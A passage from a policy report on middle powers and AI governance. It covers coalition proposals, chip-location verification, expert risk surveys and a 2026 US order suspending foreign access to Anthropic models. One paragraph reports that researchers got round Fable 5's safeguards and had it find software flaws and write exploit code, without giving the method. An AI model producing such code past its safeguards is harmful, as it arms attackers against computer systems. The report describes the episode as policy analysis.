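Middle powers could also accept that others will build the best models, and jointly offer the leaders things they need in return for access and safety conditions such as tests before release. Forethought, a research organisation, bases its version of this proposal on American rivalry with China. It is unclear which of the two will build superintelligence first, so help from Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should be worth a lot to Washington.

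The Stanford memo lists other sources of leverage, including critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data and a market too large to ignore. Leicht adds sites for data centres. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht suggests that American developers might like to build abroad to reduce the political risk of having all their computing power in one country. They would do so only where a host could get a big data centre running in about 18 to 24 months, rather than four years.

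Such leverage may work only once. If a country cuts off minerals or energy, its customers will look for other suppliers, and its next threat will be weaker. Some members also have less leverage than others. Brazil has energy and India has data, but Kestria has little of either, so it would gain only if stronger members bargained on its behalf.

The Netherlands has the strongest leverage because it is home to ASML, which makes lithography machines. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls restricting their export an appealing "desperation move" for countries that AI is leaving behind, even though it might not serve Dutch or European interests. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes a proposed Match Act that would make American allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Congress could therefore begin deciding who may buy the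 Dutch machines before a coalition of smaller states had used them as leverage.

Members would also have to decide how closely to align with one superpower. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls alignment a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access, and advises countries to put the terms in writing and keep a way out. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends joining as many AI safety groupings as possible, much as countries sign several trade agreements, while trying to draw in both superpowers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that "swing states" can gain influence over AI's rules because AI systems are so opaque. For example, a country that both superpowers trusted to test such systems would have something neither could provide for itself, and this role would support both its sovereignty and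 global safety.

### A coalition for binding limits

The most ambitious proposal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge. A paper by the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI starts instead with middle powers, and works as follows:

1. Members accept inspected limits on dangerous AI research. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
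2. If an outsider crosses an agreed red line, all members impose penalties together. These rise from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, until each superpower would rather join than be the last one isolated. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, argues that a coalition does not need to include every country if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access.

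A group with 20% of world output might control very little AI computing power, since most of it is in the United States and China. The group's early members would also suffer first. If Kestria restricted imports of American AI services, its hospitals might lose the model they use, which is the harm Kestria feared from Washington. The United States could then offer Kestria a private exemption in return for leaving. The coalition could punish members that left, but heavy penalties would make governments more reluctant to join.

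MIRI's *The Coalition* cites two precedents to address the broader doubt about whether rivals would ever accept such burdens together. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against the Islamic State. These cases show that enemies can cooperate against a threat they both take seriously. But in both, the threat was an army already taking territory, while superintelligence is still a forecast. Many coalition members would also be acting against their own ally and main supplier.

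### What twenty middle powers have enacted

All three proposals need governments that are able and willing to set terms for AI built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such governments had done by 30 July 2026. The sample ranges from France, Japan and Britain to Kenya, Peru and Taiwan, and includes the European Union as one jurisdiction.

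Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers looked for provisions on four subjects:

- assessing risks to whole sectors or societies;
- evaluating models and checking claims about them;
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

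They recorded who had to act and with what legal force. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish a gap in the law from a gap in the research.

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 laws, strategies, bills and guidance documents. Only 85, or 22%, are binding, and the European Union and Brazil account for 44 of those. About half the jurisdictions have no binding rules of their own on general-purpose AI. Japan and Kenya address all four subjects but have no binding provisions. South Africa has nothing in force or proposed.

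Very little of this applies to developers abroad. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but their detailed findings include the Korean one. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious incidents. Most other rules apply to those who use, buy or distribute AI, such as banks, online platforms and government departments.

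Eleven jurisdictions have created bodies to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order a company to change its model.

Pooling these rules would also be hard. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. South Korea starts at 10^26 and adds two conditions, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 could face the stricter rules in Europe but not in Korea. Most of the others use verbal descriptions instead of a number, so there is no obvious threshold to align.

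The findings are particularly discouraging for a coalition against superintelligence. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what people do with AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Inspectors can test a system's capabilities before release, but they can detect a forbidden use only once it happens. Schwab and colleagues conclude that national law contains little that an international agreement on the most serious dangers could build on.

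The study covers what legal texts require, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study leaves out defence and national security. Its categories come partly from EU law, which partly explains the EU's strong showing.

### The case against pressing the leaders

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how the United States and China develop AI. Leicht accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but contends that outside pressure fails and that attempting it does harm.

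Leicht argues that foreign regulation of American AI developers fails because a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. The United Nations has no power over a major state that refuses to cooperate. Europe's data protection law changed how foreign firms behaved, but officials worked it out before the subject attracted much political attention. AI already has the attention of presidents, and Leicht expects even a Democratic administration to resist foreign rules for American companies.

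One harm is that American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import. Campaigners also make treaties harder to get when they announce that they want to use foreign laws to constrain the United States. They ask their own governments to use their limited influence over Washington for the benefit of the whole world. Leicht adds that safety advocates have been slow to support European computing projects because they fear creating another competitor in the AI race, and that this reluctance makes them look indifferent to their own countries' interests.

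Leicht argues that middle powers should work on defences against AI misuse, on incomes that AI might shift to American companies, and on preventing wars that uneven access to AI could start. A middle power that cannot regulate the models would have to pay for defences, some of which would also help other countries. Countries that became stronger this way might eventually influence AI development.

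Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers have already made this change, since their rules mainly cover the use of AI. This weakens the claim that governments are wasting their influence on American laboratories. But it does not show that more pressure would work, and governments could just as well have few binding rules on developers because they share Leicht's pessimism.

The study also reports a disagreement about how much European rules affect other countries. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to its European customers, so that the rules change little elsewhere. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it worldwide. If so, European rules could improve safety in Kestria without any coalition, as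 long as the EU was willing to enforce them.

Oladimeji, writing about Nigeria, objects that Leicht's advice suits countries such as Canada and Britain, whose interests AI developers already notice. Nigeria has 220 million people and almost no representation where the decisions are made. For a country in that position, joining others may be the only way to be heard on either access or catastrophic risk.

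Events since January partly support both sides. The leaders who signed the Finnish president's call in September seem to see global safety as part of their national interest. But signing required little of them, and President Trump rejected any international scheme that same month, as Leicht would have predicted. Leicht's criticism is much stronger against a coalition that threatens the United States than against joint purchasing or shared testing, which members could justify by their own interests alone.

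### What inspectors would need to see

Countries will accept a limit on AI only if they can check that others are keeping it. Take the limit of 10^24 calculations in Scher and colleagues' draft, and suppose that each H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second during training. A run at the limit would then need

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 days of work by one chip. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, would take five years, while 1,000 chips would take a month. Inspectors would therefore have to know how many chips a country has, which of them work together and what they are doing.

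| What inspectors check | What they would need to know | What a state might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The number, owner and location of advanced chips | Military stocks; targets for an attack |
| Data centres | Power use, and the connections between machines | Weak points; customers' private data |
| Training runs | How much computing a run used, and for what purpose | Trade secrets; model parameters; secret projects |

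Checking only one of these would leave easy ways to cheat. A government could declare every data centre but hide 1,000 chips in a warehouse, or declare every chip but use a hospital's computers for a forbidden run at night.

Inspection works best when the banned activity looks different from any legal activity. A superintelligence project might be easy to recognise if it needed an enormous site with no other purpose. But companies can train new models and serve customers on the same kind of chips, so inspectors might have to look inside ordinary commercial data centres.

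Letting in foreign inspectors conflicts directly with digital sovereignty. An American or Chinese general would worry that a rival's inspectors were really choosing targets for sabotage, while Kestria would worry about foreigners near its patients' records. But Kestria also has more to gain from inspections than the superpowers do, because it cannot spy on them as they can on each other.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

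A dispute in 2025 showed how quickly a check on chips can look like an attack on sovereignty. In May, members of both American parties introduced the Chip Security Act to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The bill would have required makers of AI chips to add location verification to their chips before exporting them, according to Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that the company was to sell in China. Fortune (2025) reported that officials were concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited as evidence that American legislators had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown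 was mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) connects the remark about legislators to the Chip Security Act.

Neither point shows that the H20 had such a feature, because the bill was not law and a mature technology may still be absent from a particular chip. But Chinese buyers could not easily rule the feature out, since they had not designed the chip and a modern chip has billions of components.

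Nvidia denied the charge and then answered both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It wrote that its chips had no remote off switch and that no government should require one, because hackers could exploit it. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could have let others tamper with the system. Nvidia also compared an off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

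This is a good argument against a hidden off switch, but a weaker one against a location check that the owner knows about and that cannot affect how the chip works. Nvidia itself supports monitoring software that customers agree to use. It also has a commercial reason to oppose controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026.

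In March 2026 a House committee approved a version of the American bill by 42 votes to 0, but accounts differ on what it required. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and let them count existing security practices towards compliance. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a congressional press release, says it did require location verification. In December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described pending bills that would require trackers on some chips. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

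Much of the problem is who receives the information. Under the American bill, US officials would learn where exported chips were, but China would learn nothing about chips in the United States. The same device could support a treaty if both countries had to use it and an international body received the results. Kestria would also want its own engineers, or others it trusted, to confirm that the device could not switch anything off.

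### Checking with less intrusion

A check on a chip's location can reveal very little. A trusted server could send a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers could narrow this down to a region without identifying the building or reading any data. A cheat could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could make it seem closer only by moving the chip or stealing its key.

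Checking a training run is harder. Schwab and colleagues point to research on hardware and cryptographic methods that could verify how much computing a run used without exposing the model's parameters. In one arrangement, a developer would save a sealed digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would later choose some intervals at random, and a computer trusted by both sides would repeat them. The inspectors would see only whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals and inspectors checked 300, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval (1 − 0.99^300).

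These methods work only for chips that inspectors know about. Hidden data centres and smuggled chips send no fingerprints, so the trade in chips would still need close watching. Each side would also fear that the other had tampered with the trusted computer.

Independent testing of finished models is further along. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already evaluate frontier models before release, with developers' permission. Evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to run their tests. None of the 101 documents in Schwab and colleagues' study requires such testing or sets out consequences if it isn't done.

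Middle powers could change that in their own laws without waiting for a treaty. They could also try location checks and sealed training records in their own data centres, with inspectors from other coalition members. Kestria would then see how much foreign inspectors learn about its hospitals, and the coalition would have a tested method to offer Washington and Beijing.

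## How the risks rank by likelihood, severity and time horizon

The four views rest on different beliefs about how likely each danger is, how bad it would be and how soon it could arrive. In one large survey from the second half of 2025, AI specialists estimated the chance of catastrophe over five years. In another large survey from the same period, leaders from business, government and research scored global risks over two and ten years.

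### What 272 AI experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel assessed 24 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which combines 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

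For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion or more in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

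| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 56% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 57% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 61% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 42% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 53% |

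Misalignment is the category closest to loss of control. Its figure fell by a reported 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a starting figure of 17%.

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether those experts are right. They overlap so much that the order of the first four risks is unreliable. Ranking by average severity gives a different order, with dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics tied at 3.49 out of 5 and power centralization at 3.47.

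Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

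### What the remaining shares can show

Larger risks can fall by more percentage points, so the share of the original risk that remains after mitigation is a fairer comparison. Dangerous capabilities fell by 10 points and power centralization by 7, but similar shares remained, 56% and 61%. Because the figures with mitigation are rounded, both shares could be about 58%.

Competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, is the exception at 42%. The experts apparently thought that modest efforts could calm such a race. One suggested that developers could police each other through a mutual insurance company, but was less sure what would work internationally. The low figure may therefore reflect optimism about races between companies more than about the race between the United States and China.

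The estimated risk of power centralization may have fallen less because the measures experts imagined were aimed at other problems. One expert wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust action is slow.

The shares cannot show which measures would work, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario brief. One expert might have pictured better incident reporting and another strict licensing. The experts were also not asked what any measure would cost. Different experts rated different risks, with 68 claiming expertise in competitive dynamics and 125 in misalignment, so some of the gap between those risks may come from differences between the two groups.

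### What the categories hide

The 18% figure for power centralization is not an estimate of the chance that leading states will subordinate the rest. The category covers the concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups", which could be companies, individuals or states, and the experts interpreted it differently in their comments. One pointed out that ten companies, most of them in AI, make up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Another expected established developers to squeeze out start-ups. A third, the only one of the three to raise an imbalance between countries, wrote about the global South's exposure to the concentration of AI in the global North.

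The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers makes several other risks more likely, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

A "catastrophe" in this study could also be much less dramatic than the word suggests. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years, and one expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. Another calculated that the threshold would be met if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries lost a year's work, even if society as a whole was flourishing. If two experts both answered 20%, one might therefore have been thinking mainly of fraud and the other of mass death.

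Treating a $100 billion loss, a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule as equally severe is an ethical judgment. If $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death counts for $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. On that scale, a given chance of permanent authoritarian rule would count for far more than the same chance of a $100 billion loss.

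Five years is a short period over which to assess the dangers that people on both sides fear most. If loss of control depends on AI systems much more capable than those of 2025, most of the risk may come after 2030. The effects of dependence also build up gradually. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster crossing the threshold than a slow social change.

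The panel's make-up also matters. Of the 211 experts who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe, 17 were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. It is possible that no African expert rated power centralization. The panelists were also specialists in AI risk, who in past studies have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters have. Estimates in forecasting tournaments of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though these were for a disaster that kills around 800 million people.

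The broad pattern therefore deserves more weight than the exact percentages. A mostly Western panel of AI risk specialists put concentrated power in the same range as misaligned AI, while people who debate AI sovereignty have so far paid little attention to catastrophe.

### How the order changes between two years and ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* covers 33 risks, so it shows how AI compares with wars, weather and recessions. The Forum collected 1,302 usable survey responses in August and September 2025. About 56% came from Europe and North America, and more respondents came from business than from any other sector.

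| Risk | Most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 12th | 15th | 11th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd | 28th | 20th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |

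Geoeconomic confrontation means using sanctions, tariffs, trade controls and similar tools against other countries. It would include American restrictions on chips and models, but also a tariff on steel. Of the 33 risks, geoeconomic confrontation was the only one that respondents expected to become less severe over the decade. AI, by contrast, rose from 30th to fifth, which Elsner's *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* describes as the largest jump of any risk between the two horizons.

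Fifth place for "adverse outcomes of AI" could reflect fear of mass unemployment as much as fear of a runaway system, because the category covers any harm from AI to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The Forum's chapter on the subject gives more space to jobs, social cohesion and military use than to loss of control, although the Forum calls loss of control the "ultimate threat". The rankings therefore do not clearly support the view that coercion between states is the problem for now and AI itself is the problem for later.

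The Forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years either because respondents see its harms as distant or because they count those harms under other headings, such as disinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, AI could have ranked much higher on a shorter list that merged these headings, even if respondents held the same views.

### Why a rank is not a probability

The table's first column comes from a different question than the other two. For 2026, each respondent chose the risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and the World Economic Forum counted the votes. AI came eighth with 4%, or about 50 people. For the longer horizons, respondents scored the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. A small group of very worried people can lift a risk to eighth place in a vote but has little effect on an average, so AI could rank eighth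 for 2026 and 30th over two years without contradiction.

Neither number is a probability. A score of 6 could mean that a risk is likely and fairly bad, or unlikely and terrible. Ranks contain even less information because they leave out the distances between scores. If ten risks had average scores between 4.0 and 4.1, a change of a tenth of a point could move one of them nine places. A government that budgeted by rank could spend very different amounts on risks that respondents rated almost equally.

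The answers also depend on whose risk people are thinking about. In a separate Forum survey, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI was among the top five in 20 countries and came first in three, including Germany. It was second in Ghana and third in Indonesia, so worry about AI's harms extends beyond the countries that build it. In India, cyber insecurity came first.

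All these surveys took place before the US government restricted Anthropic's models, which might have raised concern about dependence, and before the Hugging Face break-in, which might have raised concern about loss of control.

### An example in which the order reverses

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of time horizon. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that Kestria's hospitals lose their foreign AI system and that 500 patients die as a result, an average of 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that a global AI catastrophe would kill 1% of people everywhere, or 80,000 of Kestria's eight million people and 80 million of the world's eight billion. The chance of this catastrophe is 0.05% a year for the first five years and then 0.5% a year as AI becomes more capable.

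Over five years, Kestria can expect 500 deaths from losing the system and 200 from the catastrophe. The table shows how the comparison changes when the government looks further ahead or counts more people. Its figures are sums of yearly averages, without the small correction for how a catastrophe would change later years.

| What the government counts | Expected deaths from losing the system | Expected deaths from the catastrophe | Larger risk |
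|---|---|---|---|
| Living Kestrians, 5 years | 500 | 200 | Losing the system |
| Living Kestrians, 20 years | 2,000 | 6,200 | Catastrophe |
| Everyone alive, 5 years, if only Kestria is dependent | 500 | 200,000 | Catastrophe |
| Everyone alive, 5 years, if half the world is equally dependent | 250,000 | 200,000 | Losing the system |

As the third and fourth rows show, an analyst comparing national and global risks can easily make the mistake of counting a catastrophe's victims in every country but the victims of dependence in only one. Each loss of a supplier harms a single country, but it can happen to many countries. In this example, dependence is the larger risk over five years if more than 40% of the world's people live in countries as exposed as Kestria.

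The probability of a disaster is also of little use unless its size is known. A catastrophe that just reached the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths would kill about 1,000 Kestrians if it struck all countries equally. At a probability of 21.5%, that is 215 expected deaths in Kestria. The invented catastrophe has almost the same expected toll, 200 deaths, because it is 80 times as deadly but has only a 0.25% chance of happening within five years.

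### How much future people should count

So far the example has left out people who are not yet born. Suppose the catastrophe would also do lasting damage to later generations of Kestrians, and that this damage is as bad as another million deaths. Let *w* be the weight that the government gives to a future person compared with a living one. Over five years, the expected harm to Kestrians from the catastrophe is then

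200 + 0.0025 × 1,000,000 × *w* = 200 + 2,500*w*

If *w* is 0, losing the hospital system remains the larger risk. The two risks are equal when *w* is 0.12. When *w* is 1, the catastrophe is more than five times as bad, at 2,700 to 500.

The value of *w* is an ethical question, so surveying AI experts cannot settle it. The best argument for full weight is that a person's date of birth makes no difference to how much they suffer. A ruined health system would harm a Kestrian born in 2060 just as much as one born in 2000. The argument against full weight is that a government answers to the people who elect it and pay its taxes, and may owe them more than it owes others, including people in the future.

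Extinction raises a further problem, because most of the future people affected would never exist. Some people think preventing billions of good lives would be an enormous loss, while others think nobody is wronged by not being born, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die. Someone who holds the second view can still give full weight to people who will be born in any case and would inherit a worse world.

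A minister may discount harm in 2060 because nobody can predict it, or because Kestria might have recovered by then. Both are good reasons to lower the estimate of damage, but they are easily mistaken for reasons to give the people harmed less ethical weight. The estimate can also affect the ranking more than the ethical weight does. If the lasting damage were equivalent to 100,000 deaths instead of a million, the total would be only 450 even at full weight, and losing the hospital system would remain the larger risk.

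Giving weight to future people does not automatically rank the global danger higher. If dependence kept later generations of Kestrians poor or politically subordinate, that harm would count too. It would have to add the equivalent of 2,200 expected deaths for dependence to equal the catastrophe at full weight.

The other choices also mix facts and values. How fast the danger grows, how many countries depend on foreign AI and how many people an outage would kill are empirical questions, though the evidence on some of them is poor. Whether Kestria's government should count foreigners equally is an ethical question. The choice of horizon is partly empirical, because it depends on when a harm is likely to arrive, and partly ethical, because it depends on how far ahead a government ought to care. A minister who faces an election in two years has a motive to choose a short horizon, which is a reason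 for analysts to show the results for several horizons.

### The largest risk is not always the best use of money

A government also has to know how much of each risk it can remove. Suppose Kestria could, for the same price, either set up a backup for its hospitals that prevents 80% of the deaths from losing the system, or join an international testing programme that reduces the chance of the catastrophe by a hundredth. Over five years, the backup would save 400 Kestrians, while the testing would save 2,000 people worldwide, two of them Kestrians. A government that counts only its own citizens would buy the backup, and one that counts everyone equally would join the programme.

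Cooperation and a longer horizon can make these two answers agree. If enough countries joined the programme for it to halve the danger, Kestria could expect to save 100 of its own people over five years, still fewer than with the backup. Over 20 years it could expect to save 3,100, compared with 1,600 from the backup. Kestria would then have a selfish reason to contribute, provided the other countries would not go ahead without it.

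## Whether national control protects a country from losing access

The value of a backup for Kestria's hospitals depends on whether a foreign supplier might stop serving them. The sudden withdrawal of a leading AI model was a hypothetical danger until June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter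 to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered a bank in Canada, an Indian student in California and Anthropic's foreign employees.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, as it told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

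Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's account, from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it.

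On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went first to approved American organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious weaknesses.

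### A doubtful legal basis that worked anyway

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used either power to restrict access to a running AI model, or applied the second to every foreigner worldwide.

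The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but the model's parameters never leave Anthropic's servers. The department treated remote use of software as outside export controls in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

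Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the government might reply that access could leak the technology itself, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. But finished programs can also leak technology, since engineers can work backwards from them to something like their source code, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing is novel and uncertain.

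That uncertainty gives foreign customers little protection. Anthropic shut the models down within hours. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Even if a court eventually found such an order unlawful, a hospital would have had to manage without its model until then.

### A safety measure and a kill switch

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" and could turn off AI abroad whenever it liked. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* said the threat had materialised. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* reports that Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, thought the order refuted everyone who had said the United States would never order a general disruption of digital services. A leader of the French far right, quoted by Semafor, said that countries without their own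 frontier models would always depend on other powers' choices. Euronews (2026) collected calls for investment in European technology.

The European Commission was more careful. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a Commission spokesperson said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

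The British government lobbied the White House over the weekend for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that the request had "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. European and American officials discussed a scheme for trusted partners, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported no commitment from Washington.

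India's large outsourcing companies, as well as its government, are exposed to a loss of access. Under a partnership with Anthropic, Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build Claude-based products for banks, hospitals and public bodies. An order cutting off foreign users could therefore stop work that an Indian company does for customers elsewhere.

IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, rejects the kill-switch reading and treats the episode as a security problem that needed better rules. Some evidence supports this view. A company that invests in Anthropic had raised the alarm, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its filter. American officials do not appear to have asked any foreign government for a concession in return. A White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of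 "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

Other facts do not fit the safety explanation well. The order was aimed at foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. The government took no action against other models with similar abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). IAPP also cites a newspaper report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading.

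Rozenshtein also suggests that the order may have been partly a continuation of the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new restrictions. If so, the restrictions affected Europeans partly because of a domestic American dispute.

A cut-off can be both a "safety measure" and a "kill switch", because the first term describes its purpose and the second describes the power to impose it. Kestria's hospitals would lose the model whatever the motive, but the motive affects how Kestria could prevent the next cut-off. Better safeguards and joint tests would help if the US government was worried about hacking, but not if it was punishing a company or pressing for a trade concession.

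The episode is much better evidence that the power exists than of how much harm it can do. The models had been public for only three days, and customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8. Losing every American model for a year would be far worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for business customers, says that companies are particularly exposed if their software automatically adopts the newest model.

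Foreign users were also lucky that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality. Because Americans lost Fable 5 too, the order hurt Anthropic's home market, and Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement to avoid shaking confidence in the whole American industry. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need nationality-based controls. If developers build reliable ones, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans.

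### From one order to a licensing practice

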